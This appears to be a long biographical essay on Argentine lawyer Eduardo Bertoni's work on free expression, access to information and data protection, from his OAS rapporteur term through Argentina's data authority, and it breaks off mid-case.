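# Eduardo Bertoni's career in free expression, access to information and data protection

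## Legal training and the OAS free-expression mandate, to 2005

Eduardo Bertoni is an Argentine lawyer who works on freedom of expression, access to public information and data protection. He now directs a human rights centre at American University in Washington. From 2002 to 2005 he was Special Rapporteur for Freedom of Expression at the Organization of American States (OAS), the intergovernmental body of the Americas. He later founded a research centre in Buenos Aires on free expression and became the first director of Argentina's agency for access to information and data protection.

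Bertoni earned his law degree and doctorate at the University of Buenos Aires, where he has also taught criminal law and criminal procedure. He also holds a master's degree in international policy and practice from George Washington University, according to *Equipo docente*, a University of Buenos Aires list of course teachers. In 2001 he had a teaching fellowship at Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, according to *Eduardo Bertoni*, his American University staff page.

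Before the OAS he worked mostly with Argentine non-governmental groups. *Special Rapporteur*, an OAS page on the holders of the post, lists work at the Centro de Estudios Legales y Sociales (CELS), a human rights organisation, and at INECIP, a criminal justice research institute. He also gave legal advice to Asociación Periodistas, a journalists' group, and at some point to Argentina's justice and human rights ministry. So he came to free expression as a criminal lawyer, and the main legal dispute of his OAS years was over whether criminal law should protect reputations at all.

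### Three rights that overlap

Freedom of expression is the right to seek, receive and spread information and ideas without the state preventing or unduly punishing it. Access to public information is the right to obtain records the state holds. Data protection is the set of rules on how governments and companies may collect, use and share information about identifiable people. Those people can usually demand to see their data and have errors corrected.

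Free expression, access to information and data protection often support one another, but they can conflict over a single document. Someone who asks a ministry for its payroll is exercising the right of access to information, but the employees listed have a data protection interest in what the ministry releases. A newspaper archive that names a man in an old scandal is the publisher's protected speech, but it also contains his personal data.

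### The Commission, the Court and the rapporteur

Two bodies enforce human rights treaties in the OAS system, the Inter-American Commission in Washington and the Inter-American Court in San José, Costa Rica. The Commission dates from 1959. It visits countries and reports on them, and since 1965 it has had express authority to examine individual complaints. It says it had more than 12,000 finished or pending cases by 2002. When a complaint arrives, the Commission decides whether it is admissible, offers to broker a settlement and, if that fails, issues findings and recommendations. If the state does not act on them and has accepted the Court's jurisdiction, the Commission can take the case to the Court, whose judgments, unlike the Commission's recommendations, are binding.

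Article 13 of the American Convention on Human Rights protects free expression. It forbids prior censorship, meaning control before publication, but allows the law to impose liability afterwards to protect other people's rights and reputations, national security, public order, health or morals. It also forbids indirect restrictions, such as the abuse of government control over newsprint or broadcasting frequencies, and requires states to prohibit war propaganda and incitement to violence out of national, racial or religious hatred. In *Case of Herrera-Ulloa v. Costa Rica* (2004), a defamation judgment from Bertoni's term, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights set out the test for later liability: a law must already provide for it, it must serve one of the listed aims, and it must be necessary in a democratic society, not merely useful. If several measures would achieve the aim, the state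 must choose the one that restricts speech least.

The Commission created the Special Rapporteur's office in October 1997, and the first rapporteur, Santiago Canton, started in November 1998. Bertoni won a public competition for the post in March 2002 and took over that May. The office's annual report for 2003 sets out his duties. He wrote an annual report on the hemisphere and thematic studies, visited countries, advised governments on draft laws, and issued press releases or wrote directly to the authorities about serious violations. He also advised the Commission on whether to open cases from individual complaints, and followed the progress of those it opened. If a journalist was in danger, he could ask the Commission to request protective measures from the state, and the Commission could in turn ask the Court to order them.

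Bertoni could not issue binding orders. The stronger powers belonged to the Commission or the Court, and his own influence came from publicity and the quality of his legal advice. His office was also weakened by its funding. In its 2004 report, the Relatoría para la Libertad de Expresión said it received nothing directly from the OAS's regular fund and relied largely on voluntary contributions. That year they came from Argentina, Brazil, Costa Rica, Peru and the United States, with further grants from the Ford Foundation and from Swedish, Danish and Spanish donors. Relying partly on money from governments it monitored put the office in an awkward position, despite its formal independence. The Inter American Press Association, which represents publishers, declared in October 2004 that the office needed protection from political and government pressure.

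### What the office reported, 2002 to 2005

Four months into the job, Bertoni submitted his first report to the OAS member states' committee on legal and political affairs, as a General Assembly resolution had required (Bertoni, 2002, *Informe del Relator Especial para la Libertad de Expresión*). In the same year, his office began collecting national court decisions that applied international free-expression standards, so that judges in one Latin American country could more easily find and rely on rulings from another.

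Bertoni made three official country visits in 2003, travelling to Guatemala with the Commission in March, to Mexico in August and to Honduras in September. He also taught at a seminar for journalists in Port-au-Prince in July. The office reported assisting the Commission in more than ten individual cases that year, and it drafted special reports on Haiti and Panama, which the Commission published. In 2004 his travel shifted towards teaching, and between May and July he ran Danish-funded courses on free expression and access to information in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador.

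**Insult laws and criminal defamation.** Many countries in the region had *desacato* laws, which make it a crime to insult a public official. Criminal defamation laws are broader because they make it a crime to defame anyone. The Commission published a report on the conflict between *desacato* laws and the Convention in 1995, before the rapporteur's office existed. The office checked progress every two years, as it explained in the Relatoría para la Libertad de Expresión's *Leyes de desacato y difamación criminal*, a chapter of the 2004 report. Progress in repealing *desacato* laws was slow. The 2003 survey recorded one country that had repealed them, and a year later the office still listed such laws in "many States" among the region's recurring problems.

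The office's annual reports included a table of murdered journalists that gave the circumstances of each killing, the suspected motives and the state of the investigation. The office counted 11 media workers killed over their work in 2004 and drew attention to a rise in violence, according to Brazzil (2005), a magazine about Brazil. In March 2003 Bertoni took part in a seminar in Bogotá on impunity for threats against the press, which his office had convened with Colombian groups. Its conclusions mostly called on the press to report every threat, investigate and publish such cases, and train reporters to handle them.

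The 2003 report gave a full chapter to official advertising. Where the government is a newspaper's main advertiser, it can punish critical coverage without formally censoring it, by moving its advertisements elsewhere. Bertoni's office treated this as an indirect restriction under Article 13 and asked states to adopt clear guidelines and make open decisions about how they spend the money. It took the many complaints it had gathered as proof that the practice was widespread. That conclusion was somewhat hasty, because a complaint is an allegation and a paper can lose advertising for commercial reasons. But without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell punishment from a commercial decision, so the remedy makes sense even if the scale of the problem was uncertain.

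In 2003 the OAS General Assembly asked Bertoni's office to keep reporting on access to public records across the region. His staff sent a questionnaire to the member states' missions that July and checked the answers against press and civil society sources. Some states had passed access laws and others were considering them. The 2004 report added the economic argument that open records help markets work and let investors judge risk. Bertoni made this argument often in these years, including at a UNESCO seminar in Jamaica in May 2003 and in a lecture at Columbia that November on free expression as a factor in Latin American growth.

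The office's 2004 report also examined concentrated media ownership as a threat to the diversity of ideas. A separate chapter drew on European and United Nations case law to work out how the Convention's clause on hate propaganda might apply. Bertoni held that journalistic ethics are a matter for the profession and that governments may not impose them. He urged the media to address poor journalism through self-regulation, partly so that governments would have less of an excuse to intervene.

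During the Jamaica seminar, he also issued a joint statement with the United Nations rapporteur, Ambeyi Ligabo. On 6 December 2004, his office issued a joint declaration with its counterparts at the UN and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which reprinted it in its media-freedom yearbook. Such declarations do not bind states, but lawyers can cite them as a shared interpretation of the law.

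### A defamation case from complaint to judgment

The case of Mauricio Herrera Ulloa shows what the system could do about criminal defamation and how long it took. In 1995 Herrera Ulloa, a reporter at the Costa Rican daily *La Nación*, published articles that partly reproduced Belgian press reports linking Félix Przedborski, Costa Rica's honorary representative to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to illegal dealings. Przedborski filed two criminal complaints. A court acquitted Herrera Ulloa, but the Supreme Court's criminal chamber threw out the acquittal, and a new trial ended in his conviction on four counts on 12 November 1999. The trial judge rejected his defence of truth because he had shown only that European newspapers had raised questions about Przedborski, not that the accusations were true.

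The court imposed a fine of 300,000 colones and awarded Przedborski 60 million colones in damages, for which the reporter and the newspaper were jointly liable. The conviction put Herrera Ulloa's name in the national register of convicted felons. *La Nación* had to remove a link on its website between the diplomat's surname and the articles, and link the articles to the court's ruling instead. The Commission later called this prior censorship. For the diplomat, it was an attempt to separate his name from a story online, a demand people now often make under data protection law.

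On 1 March 2001 the newspaper's representative and a lawyer petitioned the Commission, which asked Costa Rica the same day to suspend the sentence. According to the Commission, Costa Rica did not. The Commission then turned to the Court, which in September 2001 ordered the state to suspend the entry in the felons' register, the publication of the ruling and the new link. Costa Rica complied. The Commission declared the case admissible in December 2001 and offered to mediate. In October 2002 it recommended that Costa Rica annul the conviction and compensate the reporter, and gave the government two months. It took the case to the Court on 28 January 2003.

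At the hearing in San José, on 30 April and 1 May 2004, the crux was how much protection an official's honour deserves. The Commission argued that people in public life must tolerate more criticism than private citizens, and that their defamation claims belong in civil courts, where the claimant should have to prove that the journalist meant harm or knew the story was false. Costa Rica replied that an official's honour is worth as much as anyone's, that removing penalties only for attacks on officials would be discrimination, and that good candidates would avoid public service if the law left them exposed. Herrera Ulloa testified that since his conviction he had held back articles he knew to be accurate. (Bertoni came back to self-censorship in a 2025 column.)

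The Court ruled for the reporter on 2 July 2004. It accepted that the law may protect an official's honour, and answered the equality argument by saying that the lower level of protection depends on the public interest of the activity, not on who carries it out. The decisive, narrower ground was that requiring a reporter to prove the truth of what foreign newspapers had alleged limited expression excessively and would deter other journalists. The Court also found that Costa Rica had denied Herrera Ulloa a proper appeal. It ordered the state to annul the judgment against him with all its effects, reform criminal appeals, and pay him US$20,000 in compensation and US$10,000 for legal expenses.

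The Court did not grant the Commission's request to order Costa Rica to bring its criminal laws into line with the Convention. It declined to consider the claim that the state had breached its duty to adapt its legislation on free expression, so the ruling did not invalidate criminal defamation as such.

### Bertoni's part, and the Paraguayan case

The petition was more than a year old when Bertoni took office. He was not one of the Commission's delegates before the Court, who included his predecessor, Canton. The Relatoría's 2003 report lists Débora Benchoam, one of the advisers named in the application, as a lawyer on his staff. Bertoni travelled to San José for the Court's session. Beyond that, the record shows only his office's general duty to advise the Commission on expression cases, which is not enough to credit him with the judgment.

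Bertoni's role is clearer in a parallel case, that of Ricardo Canese, a candidate in Paraguay's presidential campaign. In 1992 Canese questioned his rival Juan Carlos Wasmosy's ties to the former dictator Alfredo Stroessner, and he was later convicted of criminal defamation. According to the judgment of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, the Commission named Bertoni as a legal adviser when it sent the case to the Court on 12 June 2002, weeks after he arrived. By the hearing in April 2004 he was one of the Commission's two delegates. The Court ruled for Canese that August. It held that the criminal proceedings themselves had been an excessive limitation in a democratic society, according to *Attacks on the Press 2004*, the yearly survey by the Committee to Protect Journalists, a New York press-freedom group. This went further than the Costa Rican ruling, in which the Court found fault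 with the standard of proof.

Bertoni's office moved quickly to build on the first judgment. On 10 September 2004, it brought together groups that had been active in the Herrera Ulloa case for a meeting at CPJ's headquarters. CPJ, the free-expression organisation Article 19, *La Nación* and four others signed a statement that criminal defamation is a disproportionate way to protect reputations and that civil suits are a sufficient remedy. They set conditions for those suits: publishers should be liable only if they had disregarded the truth, claimants should have to prove falsity in matters of public interest, and damages should be proportionate to the harm.

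Both states eventually complied with the judgments of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. Paraguay had fully complied by August 2008, when the Court closed *Case of Ricardo Canese v. Paraguay* (2008). Costa Rica took until November 2010, by which time it had undone the conviction, repaid the damages with interest and costs, and passed a law giving defendants a full review of criminal judgments (*Case of Herrera Ulloa v. Costa Rica*, 2010).

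The wider reform that Bertoni's office and its allies wanted came more slowly. CPJ thought the two rulings appeared to signal a broad shift against criminal defamation in the Americas. In Costa Rica, a legislative committee reported in April 2004 on a bill to amend the penal code's articles on offences against honour. But at the end of that year, The Tico Times' *Fight for Press Freedom Saw Important Victory* found negligible progress on new press laws.

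Civil suits also proved to be a threat to free expression. *Costa Rica pierde juicio en Corte Interamericana por condena civil a periodistas* describes a later case in which a Costa Rican court acquitted two *La Nación* journalists of criminal defamation but still ordered them to pay a police chief five million colones, because they had relied on the security minister as their source and had not gone to the prosecutors' press office. The Inter-American Court found that this, too, violated their freedom of expression. The conditions in the 2004 New York statement were aimed at this kind of award.

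## DPLF and the founding of CELE, 2006 to early 2016

Bertoni next worked for the Due Process of Law Foundation (DPLF), a small Washington organisation that works on judicial reform in Latin America. Thomas Buergenthal, an international judge, and other former members of the UN Truth Commission for El Salvador founded it in 1996. Its first executive director, Margaret Popkin, died in 2005, and two staff members ran it together until Bertoni arrived.

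Bertoni took over as executive director of DPLF in June 2006, according to its *Annual Report 2006*, and signed the foundation's annual reports in that role for 2006 to 2008. A biography from SembraMedia, which supports digital news outlets, gives May 2009 as the end of his term. This fits with Inter-American Dialogue's *Katya Salazar*, a profile of his successor, who took charge in 2009. Many biographies, including one published by the German broadcaster DW and his own Blogger profile, have him leaving in May 2006, a month before he started. Most likely someone once typed 2006 for 2009 and others copied it.

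At DPLF he worked more on courts than on the press, though much of the work still concerned access to information. The foundation finished a two-year study of judicial corruption in Central America, which identified bribery and political interference in rulings as two of the most common forms (DPLF's *2007 Annual Report*). DPLF also compared how transparency laws affected courts and governments in six Latin American countries. In 2008 it joined a mission to Honduras, where Congress was about to choose a new Supreme Court, and recommended questioning the candidates in public and publishing their CVs. Honduras set up a web page and televised the hearings, according to DPLF's *2008 Annual Report*.

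That July Bertoni and DPLF's president, Douglass Cassel, travelled to Lima to observe the trial of Peru's former president Alberto Fujimori for alleged human rights violations and assess how open it was. They attended two days of hearings, examined the website that kept the public informed and questioned the judges about their transparency measures. They found that these measures met Peru's constitutional and international obligations. DPLF also helped advise the Inter-American Juridical Committee, an OAS advisory body, on a set of principles on access to public information, which the committee approved in August 2008.

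### A research centre in Buenos Aires

Bertoni returned to Argentina in 2009 and founded the Center for Studies on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information (CELE) in the law faculty of Universidad de Palermo. According to CELE's *History and goals*, the center was set up to supply research to journalists, public institutions, universities and civil society groups, especially in Latin America. The university paid part of the cost, and outside donors, including Google, paid the rest. Google's funding matters because CELE soon began to study lawsuits against the company.

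CELE continued to work on issues affecting the press. Bertoni (2015) outlined a paper on impunity for crimes against journalists, a problem his OAS office had tracked in its yearly tables of killings. The paper compared the remedies that Latin American states had tried, such as special prosecutors, moving cases to federal courts, and protection programmes. The centre had also been interested in the internet almost from its first weeks.

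In June 2009 CELE began collecting Argentine court orders against Google and Yahoo. It found more than a hundred preliminary injunctions from the previous few years, all with much the same facts. A model or actress searched for her name, found it on pornographic or escort sites, and sued the search engines instead of the sites. Bertoni and Compa described the judges' reasoning in *Emerging Patterns in Internet Freedom of Expression* (2010) and argued that it would not last.

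The judges held that the search engines made the harm worse by leading people to the sites, and profited from doing so. Google and Yahoo replied that they could not build a filter to catch all such content, and could at most remove specific links that the claimant identified. One judge answered that checking the internet every day would be a burden for the claimant, and that the companies were better placed to do it. Another remarked that the companies had boasted of their mastery of information but were now claiming that the task was technically impossible. In July 2009, in the first of these cases to reach a full judgment, a court ordered each company to pay the singer Virginia Da Cunha 50,000 pesos.

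Bertoni and Compa contrasted this with a British ruling from the same month. The judge, David Eady, had held that Google was not the publisher of its search results, because software compiles and ranks them without human input, and that a filter would also block many lawful pages. Bertoni and Compa added that the Argentine injunctions covered only the companies' Argentine sites, so anyone could find the same results through a foreign version. They thought it might be only a matter of time before the courts changed course.

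They were right about the direction. Carter (2013), an American law review article on the Argentine cases, records that Da Cunha lost on appeal in 2010. But their technical argument was weaker than it looked. It worked against a general filter, but the companies had already conceded that they could remove individual links. The remaining dispute was over who should have to find the links and who should decide whether they were unlawful.

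### From one lawsuit to internet policy

In January 2012 CELE announced *Hacia una Internet libre de censura* ("Towards an Internet Free of Censorship"), a book Bertoni edited as a guide for academics, professionals and policymakers. According to *Internet Regulation in Latin America* (2013), Stanford CDDRL's notice for a talk he gave there, the book covered the liability of intermediaries (the companies that carry, host or index other people's content), the handling of private data, content filtering, and which country's courts should have jurisdiction. Its stated aim was to raise legal questions rather than settle them. Also in 2012, CELE started a programme on free expression online, known by its Spanish initials as iLEI.

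Bertoni spent part of 2012 and 2013 in Washington as a Reagan-Fascell fellow at the National Endowment for Democracy, a US grant-making foundation that had earlier funded DPLF's work with indigenous lawyers in Mexico. He studied the prospects for free expression on the internet in Latin America while remaining CELE's director, according to the Endowment's *Digital Security and Press Freedom in Latin America* (2013). He also sat for several years, until 2016, on the board of the Global Network Initiative, of which CELE was a member. The initiative brings together technology companies, academics and civil society groups to work on human rights online (Global Network Initiative's *Eduardo Bertoni Joins GNI's Academic Constituency* (2022)).

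### Rodríguez v. Google

One of the search engine cases reached Argentina's Supreme Court. María Belén Rodríguez, a model, had sued Google and later Yahoo for using her image commercially without permission and linking her to erotic and pornographic sites. She wanted damages and the removal of the links (Supreme Court of Argentina, *Rodríguez, María Belén c/ Google Inc. s/ daños y perjuicios*, 2014). The Court held public hearings on 21 and 29 May 2014, the first for outside parties who had filed briefs (Marval, *Supreme Court Held Public Hearings in a Landmark Case*).

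Bertoni filed one of these briefs as a university professor and stated openly that he was defending Google's rights. He disclosed that Google Argentina and Google Inc. were among CELE's donors, and declared that he had received no money for the brief and no advice on it from either side (Bertoni, in *Presenta "Amigo del Tribunal"*). He also noted that the brief drew on CELE's published research.

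He began with the idea of a gatekeeper, a third party through which a government controls people's conduct. Governments often find this easier than controlling people directly, as when they make airlines check passengers' visas. Following the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, Bertoni listed four conditions for this to make sense. Existing penalties must have failed to stop the unwanted conduct, the gatekeeper must lack sufficient reasons of its own to stop it, the gatekeeper must be able to prevent it reliably without offenders going elsewhere, and it must be able to do so at a reasonable cost.

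Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it did nothing wrong, is too expensive for platforms. A platform that faces it will check everything before publication or close, and lawful speech will disappear along with the unlawful. Bertoni wrote that none of the intermediary laws he had reviewed used strict liability for child pornography, piracy or defamation. He considered the near-total immunity that US law gives platforms for their users' defamatory posts a victory for free expression, but acknowledged in a note that respected scholars thought it unfair to privacy and reputation.

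Fault-based liability was harder to dismiss because it depends on what a careful company should do after a complaint. Bertoni objected to letting a private complaint alone trigger liability. A search engine cannot tell whether a disputed accusation is true, and it loses little by removing a page but risks damages by leaving it up. He therefore expected companies to remove too much, including material of public interest. Chile required a judge's involvement before removal in copyright cases, and Canada required the provider only to forward the complaint to the user. Bertoni presented both as protecting users better than removal on demand.

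He later published some support for this worry. US copyright law gives online services immunity if they remove material after a rights holder complains. In a chapter of *Internet y derechos humanos II* (Bertoni, 2016), he and Sophia Sadinsky described how people had misused that procedure to take down critical speech in Latin America. They still considered the law necessary, and suggested that an independent body, perhaps an international advisory group, could give companies neutral guidelines.

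Finally, Bertoni applied Argentine press law to search engines in his brief. The Supreme Court had long protected newspapers that accurately attribute a statement to its source, and he argued that a search result always does this because it points to the page it came from. He also asked the judges to consider that Rodríguez was a public figure. This was perhaps his least convincing point, because the public-figure rule exists so that people can debate matters of public interest, and a false suggestion that a model is a prostitute contributes nothing to such a debate.

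The Court ruled for Google on 28 October 2014. Bertoni's *Supreme Court of Argentina Rules Google* (2014) summarised the judgment for American media lawyers. Under the judgment, search engines have no duty to monitor content and are liable only if they actually know that it is unlawful. That knowledge should normally come from a court or other competent authority, but a complaint is enough if the content is plainly unlawful, as child pornography is. Two judges, Ricardo Lorenzetti and Juan Carlos Maqueda, dissented in part and would have held Google liable for the thumbnail pictures because these used Rodríguez's image.

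This was close to what Bertoni had asked for, though it fell short of the American immunity he admired. His own influence is hard to measure, since several other friends of the court also argued against liability, according to Digital Rights LAC's *The Supreme Court of Argentina at the brink of a decision*, written before the ruling. The Supreme Court relied on the test again in a later case against Google, according to CIJur, an Argentine legal research site.

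The main objection is that the rule puts most of the burden on the injured person, who may need a court order while the images continue to spread. Ylarri points out in *Internet y Derechos* that Argentina's constitution protects control over one's image as part of privacy. The exception for plainly unlawful content helps only if it is clear what it covers and what notice is enough, and Bertoni admitted that this needed clarification. In the 2016 book he edited, Paula Vargas de Brea concluded that putting people's sexual images online without their consent violates their rights, and that the law should give them a remedy.

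### Against the "right to be forgotten"

In May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove certain results from searches for their name. Bertoni criticized the decision that September in the Huffington Post. His *The Right to Be Forgotten* (2014) opens with a colleague's remark that the name "right to be forgotten" was an affront to Latin America, which had spent decades trying to establish what happened under its military dictatorships. Bertoni wrote that it would be an enormous insult to that history if people involved in massive human rights violations could have search results removed because the information was old.

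He then made three more general objections. First, the ruling does not make anyone forget, because it removes the search result but leaves the page online. Only people who know where to look can still find it, which widens an existing inequality. Second, the ruling leaves the decision to private companies, and the BBC and the Guardian were already protesting that Google had removed links to their stories. Third, it applied only to searches made in the European Union, so someone in Bogotá could still find results that were hidden in Madrid.

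Instead, he took up a suggestion by the American internet scholar Jonathan Zittrain that search engines should give people a way to contest what others publish about them, so that the dispute adds information rather than removing it.

Data protection lawyers can reasonably reply that the European judges were applying existing law, not inventing a right to rewrite history. The ruling applied a 1995 data protection law to search engines, as *Alternativas contemporáneas prácticas al “derecho al olvido” en los Estados Unidos* explains. A search engine that compiles a profile of someone from scattered pages is processing personal data and has to justify doing so. The ruling also allows results to stay where the public has a strong interest in them, for instance because of the person's role in public life, so a torturer from a military regime would have a very poor claim.

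The people with better claims are mostly obscure. Edward Carter notes that scholars and courts trace the idea to the principle that people who have served their sentences should not be publicly tied to their crimes for ever. In *Democracy in the Digital Age*, Catalina Botero Marino (who held Bertoni's OAS post from 2008 to 2014), Camilleri and Cortés also considered the harm that even true information can do. Bertoni's alternative does little for such people. Someone with an old conviction usually does not dispute the facts, and a reply posted beside the search result would only draw attention to it.

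His point about private companies is stronger. In Europe, a person can go to a regulator or a court if Google refuses to remove a link. But if Google agrees too readily, nobody necessarily represents the readers who lose the link.

CELE's 2016 book and *Hacia una Internet libre de censura II* continued to argue that the European approach fits badly with Latin American human rights law. Legislators in the region have not widely adopted it. Bills in Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Uruguay failed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Argentina the Right to Be Forgotten Strikes Again*. An Argentine court eventually ordered Google to remove results on this basis, but the Supreme Court overturned the order in 2022.

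### The AFTIC nomination

In 2015 the opposition bloc UNEN nominated Bertoni as a director of AFTIC, a new federal regulator for telecommunications and information technology. Five of the seven directors were expected to be close to the government, so he would have been in a minority (Universidad de Palermo's *Eduardo Bertoni, nominado a Director de la AFTIC*). Civil society groups objected to how politicians were filling the board and asked for a transparent procedure, clarity about which minority parties could propose candidates, and requirements for technical expertise (Access Now's *Individuos y organizaciones de la sociedad civil expresan su preocupación*).

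There is no sign that Bertoni ever took up the seat. A new government took office that December and issued Decree 236/2015, which put AFTIC under a temporary administrator for six months. The government was considering replacing AFTIC and the broadcasting regulator with a single body (El Cronista's *El Gobierno fue a la Justicia para echar a Sabbatella* (2015)). Bertoni was still director of CELE in February 2016.

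## Director of Argentina's data protection and access authority, 2016 to 2020

In 2016 Bertoni moved from CELE to head the data protection directorate, the justice ministry office that enforced Argentina's Personal Data Protection Law (Law 25.326 of 2000). The law regulates habeas data, a constitutional action that lets people see, correct or keep confidential the data held about them. It also sets rules for the companies and public bodies that hold such data.

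The directorate was not independent. When the government enacted Law 25.326, it vetoed two clauses on the regulator's design. A later government acknowledged in its *Mensaje Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2018) that this had reduced the regulator's autonomy. Bertoni therefore had to judge how other parts of the government handled people's data while working inside a ministry himself.

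### A new agency

Congress passed the access-to-information law, Law 27.275, in September 2016. It covers all three branches of government, state companies and private bodies that receive public money. Congress created the Agencia de Acceso a la Información Pública (AAIP) to enforce the law within the executive branch. A single director runs the agency for a five-year term, renewable once. The government nominates a candidate, invites objections, holds a public hearing and confirms or withdraws the nomination.

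The government nominated Bertoni in July 2017. *Los guardianes de la ley de Acceso a la Información Pública* (Del Campo and Serra, 2019) reports that the hearing followed the required formalities. Decree 685/2017 appointed him on 29 August. On 25 September, four days before the access law took effect, the government issued Emergency Decree 746/2017, which also made the agency the data protection authority and put it within the cabinet chief's office. The directorate Bertoni had led became part of the agency.

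Mexico and the United Kingdom also had one authority for both rights. With a single authority, one official decides when the two rights conflict. Under a resolution the agency issued in 2018, its access and data protection directorates each give their reasons on a disputed request, and if they still disagree, the director decides. Del Campo and Serra objected that the government had consulted the public on the access law's regulations in early 2017 without mentioning the merger.

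They also doubted the agency's independence. Law 27.275 let the agency design its own structure, but the cabinet chief's office set the top level. In their view, only the constitution can create a truly autonomous body in Argentina, so the law could not deliver all the autonomy it promised. ADC, a Buenos Aires civil rights group, later recalled that during the debate in Congress, some legislators and civil society groups had proposed a board instead of a single director. The director's fixed term and public hearing were still an improvement on the old directorate. But the agency now sat within the cabinet chief's office, whose request for personal data had led to Bertoni's most disputed decision.

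### The social security data

ANSES, the social security agency, held contact details for much of the population. In 2016 the cabinet chief's office wanted them for its Public Communication Secretariat. Under the proposed agreement, ANSES would periodically send names, identity and tax numbers, addresses, telephone numbers, email addresses, dates of birth, marital status and education. The secretariat would use them to tell people about government programmes and identify the issues that mattered in each locality.

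Law 25.326 normally requires a person's free, express and informed consent before anyone processes their data or passes it on. Article 5 makes an exception for data that the state collects to carry out its functions, and article 11 for direct transfers between state bodies acting within their powers. On 13 June 2016, after several redrafts of the agreement, Bertoni signed an opinion that relied on the exception for transfers and found no legal obstacle. According to El Cronista, which saw the file, he also noted that the two offices had checked that none of the data was sensitive.

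The agreement caused an outcry when the government published it about a month later. The cabinet chief, Marcos Peña, denied any political purpose and promised to put all the messages online and let people unsubscribe. Opposition politicians threatened to sue, but Bertoni told El Cronista that such lawsuits could not succeed.

A pensioner brought a habeas data action. She had given ANSES her telephone number and email address so that it could handle her pension, and she did not want the government to use them to contact her about anything else. The first judge dismissed her claim because she had not shown any concrete harm. On 3 July 2018 the federal appeal court for administrative cases, the Cámara Contencioso Administrativo Federal (2018), reversed that decision and held that processing her data without permission was itself the harm.

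The appeal judges read the exceptions much more narrowly than Bertoni had. Following the Argentine legal scholar Marcela Basterra, they held that the state could collect data without consent only for national defence, public security or the prosecution of crime, and that informing the public did not qualify. They also cited a ruling from 2000 by Spain's Constitutional Court, which had struck down a similar clause on transfers between public bodies. The judges barred ANSES from passing on the pensioner's telephone number and email address, but the order protected only her.

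The state appealed, and the Supreme Court ruled on 30 April 2026, almost ten years after Bertoni's opinion. The judgment, Corte Suprema de Justicia de la Nación's *c/ EN* (2026), omits the pensioner's name. The majority agreed with Bertoni about the statute, holding that its plain wording required only that both state bodies act within their legal powers, and that they had done so. ANSES had collected the data for a state function, and a 2015 decree required the communications secretariat to contact citizens individually. The majority also held that the appeal judges had overstepped their role by adding a limit that Congress had not written.

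But the majority then asked whether the constitution allowed such wide exceptions. It held that consent is part of the definition of the rights to privacy and to control one's own data. Congress may limit those rights only by a law that protects another right or a legitimate public interest, is proportionate, and leaves their substance intact. The condition that public bodies stay within their legal powers excludes almost nothing, because they may never act outside those powers anyway. The exceptions therefore freed the state from needing consent in virtually every case, whatever the body, data or purpose.

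The Court struck down both exceptions on its own initiative and upheld the pensioner's win. It added that Congress had deliberately left telephone numbers off the list of basic details that need no consent. Two judges dissented because they considered the state's appeal inadmissible.

So Bertoni had read the statute correctly but was wrong that the lawsuits could not succeed. It would be unfair to blame him for applying exceptions that only judges could strike down. But he could have warned the government that the exceptions were constitutionally doubtful, since the Spanish ruling was already well over a decade old. Later that year, several participants in a consultation raised the same concern with his directorate, saying that Law 25.326 gave the state too much freedom over personal data.

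### The attempt to replace Law 25.326

Bertoni's directorate had called the consultation to consider reforming the law. In its report for the Argentine government that December, it explained that it wanted to "first listen and then write". It held more than thirty meetings with academics, civil society groups and companies, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft, and almost everyone agreed that the law needed reform. The directorate then helped draft a bill and published it for comment in early 2017. President Mauricio Macri sent a final version to Congress on 19 September 2018.

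The motive was partly economic. The European Union had recognised Argentina's data protection as adequate since 2003, and the government feared that stricter European rules would put this status at risk. The bill borrowed heavily from those rules. Organisations would have to report serious data breaches to the agency, within 72 hours if possible, and assess high-risk projects in advance. They would also have to be able to prove that they complied with the law, instead of registering their databases.

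The bill kept to the position Bertoni had taken at CELE against the European "right to be forgotten". People could ask for their data to be deleted, but not where someone needed it to exercise freedom of expression or information. The bill also exempted journalism, and only judges could order the removal of content. Argentina's executive branch presented the requirement for a judge's order as a deliberate departure from the European regulation, which lets data protection authorities order deletion.

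The bill did much less about the state's own use of data. Public bodies could still process data without consent if this was necessary for the strict performance of their duties. The bill also added email addresses to the list of basic details that need no consent. The government sent the bill to Congress eleven weeks after the appeal court protected the pensioner's email address.

Congress never passed the bill. It was still before the Senate in September 2019, and Law 25.326 remained in force in 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down parts of it.

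Bertoni had more success with Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, which is open to states outside Europe. Argentina joined it in 2019. In newspaper columns that he reposted on his blog, Bertoni (2019) wrote that the agency had worked for Argentina to join. He expected membership to help the agency investigate companies based abroad and to give Argentina a voice in international debates.

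### Fines and rulings

Bertoni also wrote that the agency had sanctioned a major global internet provider, which he did not name, and that this would have been unthinkable a few years earlier. But the data protection fines were small. In 2020 the agency opened 275 files on data protection complaints and imposed 13 penalties totalling 1,226,305 pesos, according to Marval's *Argentina's Data Protection Authority publishes its 2020 Annual Report* (2021). That was about US$13,000 at the exchange rate Marval used, too little to deter a large company. Fines connected with the Do Not Call register, which lets people opt out of telemarketing, came to about US$1 million. The failed bill would have tied fines to the minimum wage because the government considered the existing amounts inadequate.

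That year the agency also investigated the federal government's COVID-19 app, CuidAR, and published guidance on location tracking and temperature checks.

In April 2020 a man asked the social development ministry for the file on an emergency purchase of 1.7 million packets of noodles for 86.5 million pesos. The ministry replied that the file was evidence in a confidential disciplinary inquiry. Bertoni ordered its release on 1 July in Resolution 161/2020 (Agencia de Acceso a la Información Pública, *Reclamo Benetti Lisandro C/Ministerio de Desarrollo Social*, 2020).

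Bertoni held that the refusal was invalid because the ministry's access officer had signed it, and only the head of a public body or a senior official with delegated authority may refuse a request. He also found that the exception for confidential investigations did not apply, because the file came from a public purchase, not from the inquiry, and the ministry had not shown that releasing it would do any damage. The ministry had also failed to weigh the public interest in knowing how it spent emergency funds. On this point Bertoni cited the joint declaration of 6 December 2004, noting that he had headed the OAS rapporteur's office at the time. He gave the ministry ten working days to hand over the file.

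He also favoured openness in a harder case, a data protection appeal he decided on 3 January 2020. A state university had expelled a student for allegedly forging documents and claiming a qualification he did not have, and had published the decision online, where anyone who searched for the student's name could find it. The former student said this was ruining his chances of work. He asked the university to take the decision off the web or remove the link to his name, but not to delete it.

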